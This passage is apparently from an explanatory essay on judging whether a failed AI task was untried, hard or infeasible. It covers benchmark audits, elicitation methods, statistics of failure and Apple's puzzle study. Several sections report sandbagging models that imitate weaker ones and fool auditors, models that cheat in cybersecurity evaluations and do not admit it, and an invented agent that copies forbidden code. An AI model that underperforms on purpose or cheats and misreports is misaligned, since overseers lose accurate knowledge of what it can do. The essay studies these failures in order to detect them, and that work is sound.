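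Unreported failures also make tried tasks look untried. If a company spends $100,000 on a problem and publishes nothing, outsiders may conclude that nobody has made a serious attempt, and pay to repeat the failure. To prevent this, companies would have to report the problems they failed to solve, with the model, prompt and budget for each.

### The overhang argument

Cases like the factoring record encourage the view that existing models can do far more than people have got them to do. This unused ability is often called an *overhang*. The argument for it goes roughly as follows:

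1. People have tried existing models on only a small share of the tasks that the models might do.
2. On the tasks that people have tried, better prompts, scaffolds and budgets have often turned failure into success without changing the model.
3. People are still finding such improvements, so they have not yet found them all.
4. Untried tasks would respond to this kind of work about as well as tried ones.
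5. Existing models could therefore do many tasks that nobody has yet got them to do.

Most possible tasks are almost certainly untried. There is also good evidence that elicitation can make a large difference, including the scaffold changes behind the ARC-AGI-3 scores and the first Fermat run.

The main objection is that many failures come from weak models, not from too little effort to get good work out of them. A model may misunderstand a problem or prefer its own poor draft to a better one, and no prompt or scaffold will reliably fix that. One test would be to give the best model of 18 months ago the best scaffold and prompts now available and see whether it can match today's models. If most recent progress came from better elicitation, the older model should come close. Results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that it often would not, since GPT-5.6 Sol still scored far from perfect after OpenAI had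 fixed its memory, while a newer model scored close to perfect.

Another objection is to the word "usable". An expert who spends a week writing detailed instructions for one task has done part of the task. A method that needs a huge number of tokens may cost more than hiring somebody. Successes achieved in these ways show that the model can contribute, but they don't much help a user who wants the work done cheaply.

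Sceptics also ask for an example of something valuable that current models could do but that nobody has got them to do. This is not quite fair, because once somebody demonstrates an example, it no longer qualifies. Failing to think of one is weak evidence that none exist. Months of failed attempts to get a model to do a particular task are much better evidence that current models cannot do that task.

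Companies have strong reasons to look for unused abilities in AI agents, so they have probably found many of the ones that are profitable and easy to find. They have less reason to try tasks whose results nobody pays for, such as setting a factoring record or solving an obscure Erdős problem.

The fourth premise is the weakest. The best examples of successful elicitation come from games, programming and mathematics, where an agent can check its progress. A better scaffold may help much less when an agent has to judge the quality of an essay. The October run isn't clear evidence of an overhang either, because it used a new model and nobody has reported giving the same 4,000 problems to an older one with the same prompts. Existing models very probably have some unused ability, but we can't tell how much from these arguments.

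### Predicting results from what a task demands

Predicting the result of a particular untried task would be better than arguing about untried tasks in general. A benchmark average does not help much with this. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, point out that DeepSeek-R1's average of 79.8% on a mathematics competition is little help in estimating its chance of answering any one question correctly, even if we know the question is very easy. A time horizon distinguishes between tasks, but only by their length.

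The method of Zhou and colleagues, published in Nature in April 2026, rates each task on 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two are *atypicality* (how unusual the question is) and *volume* (how much there is to do). Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to "5+" (level 5 and above).

For example, a story in which Sally looks for her marble in the wrong place because somebody moved it while she was away may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Ten simple additions require no more quantitative reasoning than one, but they have a higher volume, which matters because a small chance of error on each addition adds up.

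The method works as follows:

1. A language model reads a written guide to each scale and rates every question. Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, which gave 289,944 ratings.
2. The tester runs an AI system on the questions and plots its success rate against the level of demand on each scale.
3. The system's ability on a scale is the level at which its success rate falls to 50%. The 18 abilities together make up its profile.
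4. A separate program, called an *assessor*, learns from the ratings and results to predict whether the system will answer a given question correctly. It also takes into account how easily someone could guess the answer.
5. For a new question, the language model supplies the ratings and the assessor makes a prediction. Nobody has to run the system on the question.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the idea with four scales. A system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 faces a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system falls short only on the second scale, where the question demands 4 and its ability is 2, so the method predicts failure and gives the reason. The actual assessor predicts better than this simple comparison.

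The method also helps explain why researchers disagree about whether language models can reason. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), the two sides used tests that demand very different levels of reasoning.

Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance* reports that the predictions are about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1. How good that is depends on how often the model succeeds. If a model gets 75% of the questions right, always predicting success is right 75% of the time, and 88% accuracy cuts the errors by about half. The more important result for untried tasks is that the assessors beat predictors without such ratings, especially on tasks and benchmarks absent from their training data.

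However, these new tasks still came from existing benchmarks, so somebody had already written them down and found a way to grade them. The 15 models were also early ones, up to OpenAI's o1, and they answered questions rather than working as agents. The scales do not cover an agent's scaffold, token budget or permissions. A question's ratings can stay the same when a new model comes out, but testers have to run that model on the rated questions to get its profile.

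Research tasks have a more basic problem. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), the ratings describe what a fully competent solver needs in order to answer correctly, and nobody knows what an open problem requires. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line using only school arithmetic, so a reader who had never heard of Wiles's proof would have no reason to give it a high rating for modern number theory. Even with accurate ratings, many research problems would probably fall into the "5+" category, which includes both problems just above the limit of current models and problems far beyond it.

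A prediction based on ability can also fail because of how a model tends to behave. A model that can do a task may refuse it or stop too early, and a rating of the task will not show that. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* argues for measuring these tendencies, or *propensities*, as well as ability.

### How untried tasks differ from tested ones

Every prediction about an untried task relies on its resemblance to tasks that somebody has tested. But testers prefer tasks whose results they have a way to check, and companies prefer tasks on which they expect to succeed. Both preferences mean that success rates on tested tasks tend to overstate how well agents would do on untried ones.

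Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of tasks with a checker and 30% of tasks without one. If 90% of the tasks in a benchmark have a checker, the agent will score 75%. At a company where only 20% of the tasks have one, it will succeed 40% of the time, although nothing about the agent has changed. A tester who knows both rates can correct for the different mix of tasks, but has no rate to use for a kind of task that no benchmark contains.

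In some ways, untried tasks are easier than tested ones. People neglect problems that seem dull or hopeless, and a model can solve some of these with a single prompt. Benchmark designers also discard tasks that models already do well, as Epoch did with its chart-making task. Nobody has filtered the untried tasks this way, so they still include easy ones.

Difficulty varies within a field too. Zhou and colleagues note that real problems may be harder or easier than test questions on the same subject, and that nobody can test a general-purpose model on everything people might use it for. For an important untried task, trying a few real examples is therefore likely to be more informative than predicting from benchmarks, provided somebody can judge the results.

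## How to tell the three apart after a failed attempt

When an agent fails at the first attempt on an untried task, the task may be infeasible for that agent or only hard. If the agent refused, crashed or had far too small a budget, the attempt was not serious and the task is still untried. The questions below help to tell these cases apart. They are best asked in order, because the first ones take little effort to answer and can make the rest unnecessary.

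| Question | How to find out | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anybody complete the task as set? | Give a capable person the same materials | Go on | Infeasible as set; repair the task and start again |
| Did the agent make a real attempt? | Read the transcripts | Go on | Still untried; remove the obstacle and run it again |
| Did it have enough budget? | Raise the budget until the capability curve flattens | Go on | Use the larger budget; if the agent now succeeds, the task is hard |
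| Does help with one step unlock the rest? | Do that step for the agent | That step is the obstacle | There are other obstacles |
| Does light training unlock the task? | Fine-tune the model on a few correct examples | The model probably had the ability already | It may lack the ability, or the training may have missed it |
| Does a newer model succeed? | Run the same test on it | The obstacle was in the older model | Keep the task and test the next model |

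If an agent still fails after all this, we know only that success is rare under the conditions tested. To call the task infeasible, we also need a reason why every attempt must fail, such as contradictory requirements or a password the agent does not have.

### Checking the task

The best evidence that a task is possible is a capable person completing it with only the materials the agent gets. A reference solution is weaker evidence, because its author may have known something that the task description leaves out. (Critics of Apple's 2025 puzzle experiments, which the next section discusses, complained that some of the puzzles had no solution.)

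Faulty tasks are common even in well-known benchmarks. In SWE-Bench Pro, the agent reads a description of a change to real software, writes the code, and passes if the code passes hidden tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, with a researcher making the final decision, and judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its earlier advice to use the benchmark.

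Some hidden tests required details that the description never mentioned. Some descriptions left out requirements or pointed the agent towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass, so agents can pass some broken tasks. The best pass rate on the benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and 80.3% is about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, at most 531 are sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' higher count of broken tasks, it passed at least 105.

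OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audited 138 tasks from that older benchmark that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them. One task was to change a program that draws diagrams of code so that it would read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name failed. Three engineers had reviewed every task before the benchmark came out but missed faults like this.

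Epoch AI, by contrast, described the error rate in SWE-bench Verified as relatively low. The two assessments are compatible because OpenAI found faults in only about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, but those 82 include most of the tasks that o3 had trouble with. As agents improve, faulty tasks make up a larger share of their failures, so the few remaining failures of a strong agent most need checking. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 tasks are faulty and that no agent can pass them. An agent that solves half of the sound tasks fails 525 tasks in total, and about 10% of those are faulty. An agent that solves 96% of the sound tasks fails only 88, and 57% of those are faulty.

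Faulty tasks also flatten capability curves, because an honest agent cannot pass a wrong test however large its budget. This may partly explain why a larger budget added only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro in experiments by McFadyen and colleagues.

### Checking the attempt

The transcript of a run, which records what the agent wrote and did, usually shows whether the agent refused, misread the task, ran into a broken tool, or worked on the task and got it wrong. Only the last is evidence of inability. In doubtful cases, the tester can apply Harding and Sharadin's test for trying. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* tells testers to run a pilot study first, look for egregious failures and fix them, and record which methods helped and which did not. It mentions research in which better elicitation improved models about as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would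 have.

Reading transcripts will not catch every poor attempt. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) mentions an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A tester who read those answers would see ordinary mistakes and have no reason to suspect the prompt.

The next thing to rule out is a token budget that was too small. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. Yang picked out the problems on which the trained models did better within 4,000 tokens. On these, the original models scored 44% and the trained ones 68%. With 64,000 tokens, the original models scored 80%, so most of their apparent lack of ability came from running out of tokens. The small budget explained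 less of the gap on problems picked at 8,000 tokens, where the longer limit raised the original models from 38% to 59%, still below the trained models' 65%.

### Helping with one step

If an agent fails a sound task despite having plenty of tokens, the tester can do one step for it. If the agent then completes the rest, the difficulty lies in that step, which the tester can test separately. But the help must not amount to doing the whole task. In an example from Greenblatt and colleagues, a correct translation shows little about a model's French if the prompt includes a French–English dictionary.

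Sometimes a model fails at a problem even though it can produce every step it needs. Yang took a random sample of physics problems that an original model had solved in one to four of eight tries and that the trained version solved more often. One language model identified the step that made the trained version's answer right, and a second looked for that step in the original model's other answers. It found all 26 decisive steps, so a hint would only have supplied a step the original model could already produce. In 17 cases, the step appeared in wrong answers, where the original model had failed to carry it through.

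Helping a model with one problem may also not improve its results on others. Yang trained a small model on physics problems it almost never solved, supplying the physical set-up of each problem in five ways. The help changed how the model behaved during training, but Yang could not show that it improved results on new problems more than ordinary training did.

### Testing the tests on models with a hidden ability

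Light training means fine-tuning on a small number of correct examples. To test whether it brings out abilities that prompts miss, researchers need models that have an ability but do not show it. Greenblatt and colleagues made some by training models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. Because the researchers know how well each model does with the password, they can measure how much of that ability each method recovers without it.

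For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Training on one subject usually unlocked other subjects too, even when they had different passwords. But low-quality examples recovered only part of the ability, no matter how many were used.

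Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no examples, only a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. It worked when the locked model was already right some of the time. In mathematics, the locked model imitated a model so weak that it was hardly ever right, so the training had little to reward. This is a serious drawback, because an agent that never succeeds is the one a tester most wants to check for a hidden ability.

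*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Felix Hofstätter and colleagues, ran similar tests on more methods. According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), by Le, Tan and Williams-King, prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden abilities, though only fine-tuning worked for code. Activation steering, which adds a fixed quantity to the model's internal activations, failed.

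*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025) describes a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed on tests, and the other team tried to identify them. Using transcripts, prompts and probes of the models' activations, but without training the models, the second team classified one of the five correctly. The sandbagging models had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers, and their transcripts looked like genuine inability.

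Training on a single correct answer from the same test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. Training on other tests did not, and neither did training the models not to refuse. But even when it could use training, the second team correctly classified only two of the five models, partly because some of the honest models also improved. These errors do not matter to a tester who wants to know what a model can do rather than why it performed poorly. Taylor and colleagues warn that models locked with a password may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for reasons of their own.

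Le and colleagues then showed that changing activations can work after all. They found the direction between a model's average activations when it underperformed and when it answered properly, then set the model's position along that direction to its value for proper answers. Across eleven models with passwords, this recovered 94% to 101% of the lost performance, about as much as fine-tuning. In one model examined closely, accuracy stayed low until the position was about 60% of the way to the proper value, then rose sharply. A smaller change would have had almost no effect, and a tester might have concluded that the model had no hidden ability.

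The method needs a few cases in which the model answers properly, and an outside tester may have none. It also fails on models trained with *circuit-breaking*, which diverts the activations again every time the model processes a token.

The newest comparison makes the case for fine-tuning less clear. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on models that underperformed for different reasons. The paper's own method looks for *attention heads*, the units that perform attention in each layer, whose activity becomes less connected to that of related heads when the model underperforms, and then trains small adjustments to those heads. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after each method. The fine-tuning column is for LoRA, which trains a small set of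 added weights.

| Model and source of underperformance | Five worked examples in the prompt | Adding noise to the weights | Fine-tuning | Adjusting selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, instructions | 73% | 56% | 57% | 70% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, instructions | 20% | 41% | 74% | 77% |
| Mistral-24B, instructions | 16% | 33% | 65% | 71% |
| Mistral base, password | 58% | 16% | 39% | 52% |
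| Mistral instruct, password | 51% | 16% | 21% | 52% |
| Mistral base, circuit-breaking | 27% | 0% | 55% | 57% |
| Mistral instruct, circuit-breaking | 28% | 0% | 34% | 39% |

The first three models had scored between 17% and 27% before any of these methods. Worked examples did best on Qwen and made Mistral-24B worse. On the two models with passwords, worked examples easily beat fine-tuning, which had been the most dependable method in 2024. Fine-tuning may have done worse because its training examples came from a general-knowledge test, while the developers had locked the models on questions about hazardous subjects. If so, this is the same failure that Taylor and colleagues saw when they trained on other tests. A tester should therefore try several methods, count the best result, and use examples from the task itself whenever possible.

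### When training creates the ability

Fine-tuning produces a different system, so success afterward is evidence about the original model only if the training revealed an ability instead of teaching one. The amount of training is a good guide to which happened. Training on a single correct answer cannot teach a model to program, so if a model that programmed poorly does it well after such training, it almost certainly had the ability before.

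Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much a model takes in from its training. They point out that an ability that is hidden and one that is absent can look exactly the same beforehand. Their measure is

EDL = Σᵢ ℓᵢ − n · L,

where ℓᵢ is how badly the model predicts the i-th training answer just before it learns from it, and L is the final model's average error on new questions. Both are in bits. A model that guesses at a yes-or-no question has an error of 1 bit, and one that is nearly certain of the right answer has an error close to 0.

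Suppose that two models each train on 100 yes-or-no questions. Both start by guessing, which gives an error of 1 bit per question, and both end with an average error of 0.1 bits. The first reaches that level after three examples, so its errors add up to 3 × 1 + 97 × 0.1 = 12.7 bits. Its EDL is that total minus the 10 bits it would have accumulated at its final error level, or 2.7 bits. The second improves steadily, so its errors add up to about 55 bits and its EDL is about 45. The first model hardly needed to learn anything, while the second had to get the ability from the data. EDL depends on the training method, though, and no particular number of bits separates revealing an ability from teaching it.

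Researchers disagree about which of the two reinforcement learning does. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 tries at each problem, the original model solved all 29. Yang found similar results with larger models and harder problems. Newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points to the trained models' scores on any of the four test sets. Most of the gains came from finishing within the token limit or from being right more often on problems the original model could already solve.

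Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, provide the best evidence on the other side. They trained a small model from scratch on puzzles about shortening strings of letters, so they knew everything it had seen. If the rules allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a", the string "bae" takes two steps to shorten, first to "bc" and then to "a". After reinforcement learning, the model had invented shortcuts such as going directly from "bae" to "a". It used them to solve puzzles from the two hardest levels, none of which the original model had solved in 1,024 tries each.

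The shortcuts are new, and Abdulsalam and colleagues could check that they were valid. But those puzzles were hard because the ordinary solution did not fit into 256 tokens. With a longer limit, the original model could in principle have solved them step by step. So the training clearly created a new method, but it is less clear whether it created an ability to solve new puzzles.

*KARL* (2026) reports a similar result for an agent, whose best score in two attempts after training was higher than the original model's best in sixteen. The paper presents this as evidence of new ability, but sixteen attempts are too few to establish that, because a model that succeeds on 2% of attempts has a 72% chance of failing all sixteen.

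On this evidence, reinforcement learning mostly makes rare successes common, and it can sometimes combine simple skills into new methods. If an agent succeeds after a few examples, the task was probably hard for the original model, or the tester had not found the right prompt. If it succeeds only after long training, the original model may well have been unable to do it.

### Retesting with newer models

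Ethan Mollick, who writes about the use of AI at work, recommends keeping an "impossibility list" of tasks that AI almost managed but failed in one's own experiments, and retrying them whenever a new model comes out (quoted in Willison, 2024). His example in July 2024 was writing a satisfying puzzle or mystery. The name is misleading, since the items are failures of particular models and not impossibilities, but the habit is a good one. Mollick's essay *Gradually, then Suddenly* explains why small improvements deserve a retest. Digital cameras, for example, remained niche until their pictures were about as sharp as a typical Polaroid's.

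The list is much more useful if it records the prompt, scaffold, budget and success condition for each failure. Otherwise, when a newer model succeeds, nobody will know whether the model is better or the old one could also have succeeded with a better scaffold. The owner should also keep the tasks private so that the next model cannot learn the answers in training.

When a newer model succeeds at a task that an older one failed, the task may have been impossible for the older model or just hard. Only more work with the older model can settle which.

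### How much a failure tells us

Recall that n independent tries, each with success probability p, all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with n failures is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After n failures and no successes, we can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3/n. This approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

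| Tries, all failures | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A model that fails a task eight times could still have a 31% chance of succeeding on each try. In Yang's data, a trained model solved 121 physics problems that the original model had got wrong in all eight tries. Given 56 more tries at each, the original model solved 87 of them.

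The upper bound on the agent's success rate never reaches zero, however many attempts fail, so failures alone cannot show that a task is infeasible. The bound also applies only to the prompt, scaffold and budget used in the tests.

To draw a conclusion about the ability itself, we need to know how often the test would reveal it. Imagine 200 models, of which 100 have the ability, and a test that reveals it 30% of the time. Thirty of the models pass. Of the 170 that fail, 70 have the ability, so a model that fails still has a 41% chance of having it. If the test reveals the ability 95% of the time, 105 models fail and only five of them have it, so the chance drops to about 5%. In general, if the chance was q before the test and the test reveals the ability with probability s, the chance after a failure is

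q(1 − s) / (q(1 − s) + 1 − q).

| Chance before the test | After failing a 30% test | After failing a 95% test |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 41% | 5% |
| 90% | 86% | 31% |

The last row describes a common situation. If a model does well on every similar task, even a good test should leave some doubt about a single failure.

The hard part is estimating s, the chance that a method brings out an ability the model has. The best available way is to try the method on models with a hidden ability. If it unlocks 19 of 20 such models, 95% is a reasonable first estimate. That is probably too high for ordinary failures, because Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models in the ability before hiding it, which may have made it easier to bring out. Repeating a weak test adds little, because repeated attempts tend to contain the same mistakes, so the money is better spent on a different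 method.

### False successes

One genuine success shows that an agent can do a task, so one false success can overturn a correct verdict that it can't. Suppose an agent cannot do a task but gets a fake result past the checker in 2% of runs. Over 100 runs, it has an 87% chance of at least one apparent success, which would lead the tester to report that the task is hard but possible.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reported that every model it examined in cybersecurity tests sometimes tried to cheat. AISI defines cheating as breaking a task's rules, or going outside its scope, to reach the goal by a shortcut. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones.

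Asking the models was not a reliable way to find out whether they had cheated. They did not always acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it. AISI therefore combines an automated monitor with people who read the transcripts. It believes that no undetected cheating has inflated its published results, though it can't be certain. For a difficult task, reading every successful transcript is practical because there are so few of them.

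Memory can also produce a false success. In its February audit, OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks it considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not mention. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. Passing an impossible task is a warning sign, so testers can include a few on purpose, as Zhong and colleagues did.

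### One failed task from start to finish

SymPy is a Python library for mathematics. One of its functions finds every x for which xⁿ and a given number leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to a bug report, the function missed x = 0 when that remainder was 0. The bug became a task in SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI found that models often fixed it correctly but still failed the task.

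The first question is whether anybody could complete the task as set. A reference solution passes every test, so the requirements do not contradict each other. But that solution fixes three problems, including the function's failure when p is a composite number, such as 15. The tests cover all three, while the task describes only the missing zero. An engineer given the same description would fix only that. Without a lucky guess or a memory of the original fix, the task is infeasible as set, so the models' failures are no evidence that they program badly. The remedy is to describe all three problems.

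The rest of this example is invented. A tester repairs the description and runs an agent 20 times with a limit of one million tokens, and every run fails. The transcripts show that the test software crashed in five runs before the agent had changed anything. That leaves 15 real attempts, and their failures rule out only success rates above about 18%. Nine of the 15 ended at the token limit, so the tester raises the limit to four million and then to eight million, with 20 runs at each. Two runs pass at each new limit, so the success rate seems to have stopped rising, although 20 runs are too few to be sure.

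The tester then reads the four successful transcripts. In one, the agent copied the function from a newer release of SymPy, which the rules forbade. The other three are genuine, so the agent succeeded in 3 of 40 long runs, or 7.5%. The repaired task is hard for this agent but feasible.

To find out what makes the task hard, the tester adds a hint to handle composite numbers by solving the problem for each factor and combining the answers. For example, x² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 if x leaves 1 or 2, and when divided by 5 if x leaves 1 or 4. Combining these gives 1, 4, 11 and 14 as the answers for 15. With the hint, 17 of 20 runs pass, so the agent can write the code but rarely thinks of the method. If none of the 40 long runs had passed genuinely, the true success rate could still have been as high as 7%, and the tester would next have fine-tuned the model on a few similar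 repairs.

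## How arguments about AI capability confuse the three

In the SymPy example, a tester needed 80 runs and a close reading of the transcripts to reach a modest conclusion about one agent and one task. People arguing publicly about AI often draw much broader conclusions from much less evidence. Their arguments tend to follow one of two lines of reasoning, each of which shifts from one of the three meanings to another.

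The sceptic's chain starts from a failure.

| Step | What the step needs |
|---|---|
| "It failed" | A task that somebody could complete, an agent that really attempted it, enough budget, and correct grading |
| "So it cannot do it" | Failures under many prompts, scaffolds and budgets, or a reason why every attempt must fail |
| "So no such system ever will" | A feature that every future system of this kind will share, and an argument that the feature causes the failure |

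The enthusiast's chain starts from a success.

| Step | What the step needs |
|---|---|
| "It was done once" | A result that meets a stated success condition, without cheating or memorised answers, and with all human help reported |
| "So it can be done" | For "it is possible", nothing more. For "you can rely on it", a success rate and a cost, measured over repeated runs |
| "So more effort will do the rest" | Evidence that success is still rising with effort, and that the remaining tasks resemble the one already done |

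The enthusiast's middle step is easier to defend, because a single success proves more than a single failure. The argument usually goes wrong at the first or last step, because the success turns out to be smaller than people thought or the remaining tasks turn out to be different.

### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known recent case of the sceptic's chain began in June 2025, when six researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper on *reasoning models*, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. The researchers suspected that models had already seen many of the questions in mathematics benchmarks. They used puzzles instead, because a puzzle can be made larger without changing its rules.

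| Puzzle | Goal | What n counts | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | Disks | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Make the red and blue checkers in a row swap ends, by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a single checker | Checkers of each colour | (n + 1)² − 1 |
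| River Crossing | Take actors and their agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with somebody else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | Actor–agent pairs | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order | Blocks | Depends on the arrangement |

They mainly compared versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning, and ran each model 25 times on each puzzle at each size. The models could use up to 64,000 tokens but could not run code. A simulator checked every move, and a single illegal move made the whole solution count as wrong.

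On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but accuracy fell to zero for both kinds of model on large ones. Two other results surprised the researchers. As the puzzles approached the size where accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. And when the prompt included a correct algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, the models still failed at about the same size.

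Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". They also acknowledged that the puzzles cover only a small part of reasoning, but that caveat got much less attention than the paper's title.

### Refusals, output limits and an impossible puzzle

A researcher who reran the Tower of Hanoi test within days found a simpler explanation for some of the failures. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would write that the full list of moves was too long to work out by hand, give a correct algorithm, and then fill in a wrong list without reasoning about it. The newer Claude Opus 4 regularly refused to write the list at all. In these cases the models did not attempt the task, which explains the drop in reasoning tokens without assuming a limit on their ability to reason.

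The longest lists would not have fitted within the token limit anyway. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) estimates that each move takes about eight tokens, and the table uses that estimate. The table also gives the chance of writing the whole list without a mistake at two levels of accuracy per move, assuming mistakes are independent.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Perfect list at 99.5% per move | Perfect list at 99.99% per move |
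|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 248 | 86% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,040 | 28% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 8,184 | 0.6% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 32,760 | Almost 0 | 66% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 65,528 | Almost 0 | 44% |

With a limit of 64,000 tokens, 13 disks are infeasible however well the model reasons. Twelve disks are also infeasible if the model works out the list of moves in its reasoning and then copies it into its answer, because writing the list twice takes 65,520 tokens.

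Khan and colleagues are wrong that this output limit matches the sizes at which the models in Apple's study failed. Shojaee and colleagues report that the models began to fail at eight disks, where the list of moves takes only about 2,000 tokens. The limit explains only the failures on the largest puzzles.

Small errors that add up are a better explanation for the middle. Every extra disk doubles the number of moves, so a model that gets 99.5% of its moves right goes from an 86% success rate at five disks to under 1% at ten. Its accuracy per move stays the same, even though a graph of its success rate seems to show a sudden collapse. But a constant error rate doesn't fully explain the results. At a constant rate, the number of disks should not affect when the first mistake comes, yet Claude's came after more than 100 moves with ten disks and before move 50 with twelve. A model that stops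 working out the moves when the list is long would produce this pattern.

The River Crossing results had a worse problem, because some of the puzzles were impossible. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for three people whenever there were more than three pairs, and with six or more pairs that puzzle has no solution. The models scored zero on those puzzles. This does not explain all the failures, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet also could not solve the version with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

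Alex Lawsen made the points about output limits and unsolvable puzzles in *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Claude Opus wrote most of the comment. Lawsen concludes that the question is "whether our evaluations can distinguish reasoning from typing". The comment makes unsupported claims about how hard the puzzles are in theory, but its two main objections are sound.

### Tools, and Marcus's reply

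Khan and colleagues also gave the River Crossing puzzle to OpenAI's o4-mini. Without tools, it failed with five pairs and a boat that held three, and in some runs it concluded that the puzzle was logically impossible, though it is solvable. When it could write and run Python, it solved the same puzzle, and then one with 20 pairs and a boat that held four. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, also solved the smaller puzzles with Python but got the one with 20 pairs wrong. It ran a flawed plan without detecting the flaw, whereas o4-mini simulated its first plan, detected the failure and found another.

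Twenty pairs sound much harder than five, but the bigger boat makes the puzzle easy. Send two pairs across, bring one pair back, and repeat. Every actor is always with the right agent, and everybody is over after 37 crossings. So o4-mini deserves credit for checking its work, but the result is weaker evidence of an ability to handle complicated puzzles than the number 20 suggests. (The same goes for Apple's graphs, which use the number of pairs as their measure of complexity.)

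A model with Python is also a different agent from a model without it, so its success is consistent with what Shojaee and colleagues found about models that have to write out every move. But it refutes the broader conclusion many readers drew, that AI systems cannot solve such puzzles.

Gary Marcus, who promoted the paper as important evidence against language models, acknowledged that people also make mistakes on long versions of the Tower of Hanoi. But he argued that artificial general intelligence should do better, and should reliably solve the puzzle with eight disks or multiply long numbers. That is a reasonable standard for general intelligence, but the failures show only that the models of early 2025 did not meet it. Marcus gave no reason why their successors could not. It is also unclear why the standard should apply to the model alone, when ordinary chatbots already came with a code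 interpreter.

Some of Apple's findings hold up despite the criticism. Without tools, good models made mistakes in a simple, known procedure after a few hundred steps, well within their token limit, and telling them the procedure did not help. The models also seem to do better on River Crossing when the prompt uses a traditional name for the puzzle, such as "missionaries and cannibals", which suggests that some of their successes came from memory. The critics are right that the scores of zero on the largest puzzles are uninformative and that the falling token counts are not evidence of a barrier. Writing out long solutions by hand was hard for these models and, past a certain length, impossible within the token limit. The paper offered no argument about future models, so its claim of "fundamental barriers" was a guess.

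### Downloading broadband data

In *From Simple to Impossible*, Lovin and Wallsten (2025) tested agents on ordinary research work for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. Six agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google worked with a government map of American broadband by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. Each agent had 25 runs per task, with at most 50 steps per run. The oldest agent missed the last task because Anthropic had retired it.

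| Task | Average rate of complete success |
|---|---|
| Download the latest fibre data for Iowa, with exact instructions | 52% |
| The same, with vaguer instructions | 46% |
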